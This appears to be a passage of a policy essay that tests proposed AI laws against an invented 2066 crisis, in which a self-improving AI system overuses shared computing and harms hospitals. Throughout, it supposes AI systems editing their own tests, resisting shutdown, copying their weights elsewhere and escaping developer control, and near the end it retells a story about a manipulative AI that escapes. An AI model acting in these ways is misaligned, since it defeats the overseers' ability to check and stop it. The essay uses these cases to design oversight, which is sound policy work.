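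Clause 3 differs from California's plan, under which companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. State officials could then cap that share. The system in 2066 could have started, failed and stopped within a single quarter, before its first report was due. Quarterly figures would be useful for setting the allowance, but enforcing it requires continuous measurement.

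Defining what the law covers will take care. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, warns that companies could avoid a cap by relabelling AI research as something else. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by counting all of a covered system's computing toward the cap, except any that the laboratory showed had nothing to do with a successor. That would burden laboratories with ordinary paperwork, but they know far more than officials do about what their systems are doing.

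Officials would also struggle to stop a system before it does damage if they had to prove the danger first. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would make them prove a near-term catastrophic risk to a federal judge. On day 50, officials in 2066 would have known only that a system had exceeded its computing allowance. By day 71 they could easily have shown a catastrophe, but they would still have had to link it to a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The ten-clause draft would let them act on the breach of the allowance and would require the laboratory to explain it.

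A company could still challenge the law. Wiblin expects lawsuits claiming that California's plan restricts free speech, reaches beyond the state's borders or denies companies due process. The five-day hearing in clause 7 would help answer the due process claim but not the other two.

The draft leaves compensation to the ordinary courts. The SAFE AI Act, which members of the US Congress published as a discussion draft in late 2026, would go further by holding developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a rule could make managers more careful about rushed schedules. But few companies could pay $900 billion, so most victims would still depend on the state.

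A late start date could undo all of this. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If a legislature in 2066 took 257 days to pass the draft law, as Congress did after the elixir deaths, and then waited 18 months, other laboratories could each build about 80 generations before the main duties applied. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency stop orders available almost at once, and clauses 3, 5 and 7 of the draft law should take effect just as quickly.

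### A hurried law that bans the method

Suppose each system in the series wrote the training exercises for its successor and marked the answers. Newspapers call the method self-marking. Three weeks after officials stop the system, the legislature passes a one-clause Act: "No person may train an AI system on exercises that another AI system has both written and marked."

The ban is short, popular and easy to check from training records. It addresses the failure only if the system acquired an aim in training and self-marking was the cause. If the test was weak or the staff were rushed, the same failure could happen with any other training method.

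It also does badly on the three variants that a draft should cover. A laboratory could have one system write the exercises and another mark them. A successor could alter its test after ordinary training. A system trained before the ban could keep building successors by a permitted method. The ten-clause draft covers all three but is much harder to enforce.

A temporary ban would be easier to defend. If investigators had good reason to suspect self-marking, legislators could stop it for six months while the investigators tested copies of the fifth to eighth successors. But the public might treat the ban as the solution and lose interest before the legislature passed anything else.

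The Casar–Sanders proposal to outlaw superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams reported in 2026, would stay relevant longer than a ban on self-marking, because it would apply however a laboratory had trained the system. But it might not have covered the system of 2066, which did its damage by using too much shared computing and may not have been generally more capable than people.

### Both laws in 2076

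Ten years later, the ban on self-marking is still in force and every laboratory complies with it. Researchers have found a better method, so laboratories lose nothing by complying. Budget cuts hardly affect enforcement, because two or three inspectors can check all the training records.

The ten-clause law needs many more people to enforce it. Suppose eight laboratories hold licences in 2076, one examination takes 500 working days of inspectors' time, and an inspector works 220 days a year. With a 60-day wait and ten days of building, each laboratory produces a successor every 70 days. The eight laboratories together then need about 42 examinations a year, which requires 95 inspectors. The wait also makes the law affordable to enforce, because without it there would be 292 examinations a year and the regulator would need more than 660 inspectors.

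Now suppose the legislature caps the regulator's fee, so the regulator has to dismiss 40 percent of its 120 inspectors. The remaining 72 can examine about 32 successors a year, ten fewer than the laboratories build. Under clause 2 those ten can't take over until somebody has examined them.

The delay would give the laboratories a reason to ask the legislature for more inspectors, and also for automatic approval after a deadline. Automatic approval would cost the government nothing and might seem a reasonable compromise. If the legislature agreed to it, the law would keep its waiting period and its test, but about a quarter of successors would go into use without an examination. Defenders of the law should resist this change more than any other the legislature could make in 2076.

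Hospitals might also have let their backup systems decay after ten quiet years. Even a regulator short of staff could test these systems by making each hospital disconnect from shared computing for a few hours a year, when an interruption would do the least harm.

### Both laws in 2086

Suppose that by 2086 laboratories no longer build separate successors. Instead, each runs a single system that changes itself slightly every hour. This system writes no exercises and marks no answers, so the ban on self-marking, still in force after twenty years, no longer applies to anything.

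The change would also damage the better law. A 60-day wait can't begin if no successor ever arrives, and the regulator would not know when to give the test. Clause 10 lets officials adjust technical limits, but a court might rule that it does not let them redefine "successor". Legislators could prevent this in 2066 by treating a system as a new successor whenever its results on a standard set of tasks had improved by a stated amount, or after 60 days of continuous change, whichever came first. The technology would not exist yet, so they might get the definition wrong. The three-yearly review would give later legislators a chance to correct it.

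The computing allowance would go out of date more predictably. If the computing needed for a given piece of work halved every two years, an allowance fixed in 2066 would permit 32 times as much work in 2076 and about 1,000 times as much in 2086. The regulator would have to lower the allowance repeatedly, and laboratories would object each time.

Several clauses would need little or no change. Hospitals would still need backups, suppliers could still measure computing, and the board could still investigate. The custodian could copy each system every week instead of copying each successor once. The ten-clause law would probably count as a durable regime in 2086 if officials had kept revising the definitions. Otherwise, it would still have inspectors and a budget but would not cover the most important systems.

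### If nobody can stop the system

In a version of this example with one fact changed, officials try to stop the system on day 88 and fail. If the system kept to its schedule, it would build its thirty-sixth successor on day 360.

The draft's stop order, its restart conditions and perhaps its investigation would then be useless. Only the protected test, the computing limit, the waiting period and the hospital backups might still have helped, because each either applied before day 40 or does not depend on controlling the system.

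Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". A response plan is useful only for the first kind. For the second, governments have to prepare in advance, for example with physical power switches that only people can operate, and with hardware that runs an autonomous system only with a cryptographic authorisation. The hope is that these measures would turn an "impossible" incident into an "extremely costly" one.

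Hospital backups would help here too. Officials might hesitate to cut the power to data centres if they expected thousands of patients to die. They would be more willing to do it if hospitals could manage for ten days.

The argument works only if the system needs machines that governments can find and switch off. Gruetzemacher accepts that a capable system could spread to consumer devices, which would be much harder to reach. Christiano also expects shutdown to be harder than it sounds, because AI systems might have advantages in hacking, persuasion and the use of robots. Wiblin reports that under the proposal from California's experts, each company would have to test its shutdown plan in advance against a model that resists, a model that copies its weights elsewhere and outsiders who gain access to the controls. The ten-clause law should include the same requirement. Without it, officials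 could discover on day 88 that the stop order did not work.

### If one country refuses to join

Suppose officials stop the system, as in the original example, and every country with a large AI industry except one adopts the law. A laboratory in the country without the law could build seven successors in the 70 days that a laboratory elsewhere would need for one. Other laboratories might move there, and their home governments would face pressure to drop the waiting period.

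Amodei gives this kind of danger as a reason not to stop AI development altogether, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The worry is reasonable, but its seriousness depends on what the refusing country can do alone. If it has to buy chips abroad or rent computing from members, members can refuse to supply any laboratory that has not deposited its successors. They have much less influence over a country that makes its own chips.

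*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a broader agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. A reluctant country would give up fewer existing benefits than under a general ban. But a halt also makes refusal more tempting, because even a slow laboratory can take the lead if everyone else has stopped.

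Members could agree to shorten the waiting period if the outsider got too far ahead. That would reassure laboratories, but it would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, possibly because of poor intelligence about the outsider. It would be safer to keep the full waiting period and bar unexamined foreign systems from the shared computing that hospitals and power companies use.

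Some of the law would work without the country that refused to join. Members could still protect their hospitals, measure computing on their own territory and share reports with each other. That country might also change its mind after a failure of its own, or because its hospitals had been among those that lost power in 2066.

### Why officials would probably reform an existing regulator

The laboratory in the example has a licence, so somebody must have granted it. Even if the example didn't mention a licence, AI regulators would probably already be at work by 2066.

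In 2026 California already had a reporting law for frontier developers. It had also passed two laws to establish independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations made that November proposed amending this framework. In Congress, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Even the voluntary White House accord had led to a government office, the SI Force, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

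None of this guarantees forty years of regulation. AP reports that President Trump encourages "self-policing", and a later government could abolish what earlier ones had built. But the 2066 crisis could lead to the first AI regulator only if every country involved had gone four decades without creating one, or had closed any it created, even as systems grew more capable and smaller failures occurred.

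An existing regulator would speed up the response, because it would already have inspectors, a list of laboratories and the legal power to enter them, and legislators could amend a familiar law. But its officials would have good reason to favour an explanation that blamed the laboratory and hid their own mistakes. They had granted the licence, accepted a test that an AI system could edit and failed to hear about the near miss of 2064.

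Other institutions would also try to protect their authority. After the 2026 elections, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a report that Lau and colleagues cite. By 2066, several agencies and committees might share responsibility for AI, hospitals and computing services. Each could support a reform in principle but oppose any version that moved its staff or budget elsewhere. The independent board in clause 8 would help, because its findings would come from people who had no part in the original decisions.

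### A fictional crisis written to support international rules

Other writers have used invented crises to argue for a policy. The Israel Democracy Institute's short story *Man vs. Machine* describes 13 days in December 2023. A small company has built an AI system that persuades people to take part in demonstrations. The system escapes its controls after a trial near Paris and provokes riots around the world. An American attempt to switch it off fails, and China disconnects from the global internet. The UN Security Council asks technology companies for help and grants them immunity, and they shut down the system's cloud accounts, but by then about 200,000 people have died.

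In the story, the UN secretary-general concludes that AI is "not an internal regulation problem, but a challenge to the global order". The plot supports part of this, since the riots immediately cross borders, the United States and China first blame each other, and no single government can end the crisis. A better line of communication between the two countries could have saved several days.

The story is less convincing about domestic rules. The company tested a system designed to manipulate crowds on real people, without any means of oversight. An ordinary national law could have required an outside examination before that test or limited the system's access to social media. The story could just as easily have had an inspector refuse permission in November, with no crisis afterward.

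The ending also depends on the author's decision that the attempt to stop the rogue system would succeed. The companies' tool can't reliably distinguish the system's accounts from others, so factories, schools and businesses lose their services too, but the riots end within a day. Readers who doubt this outcome can't check it. The 2066 example has the same weakness, since its author chose a system that officials could stop on day 88.
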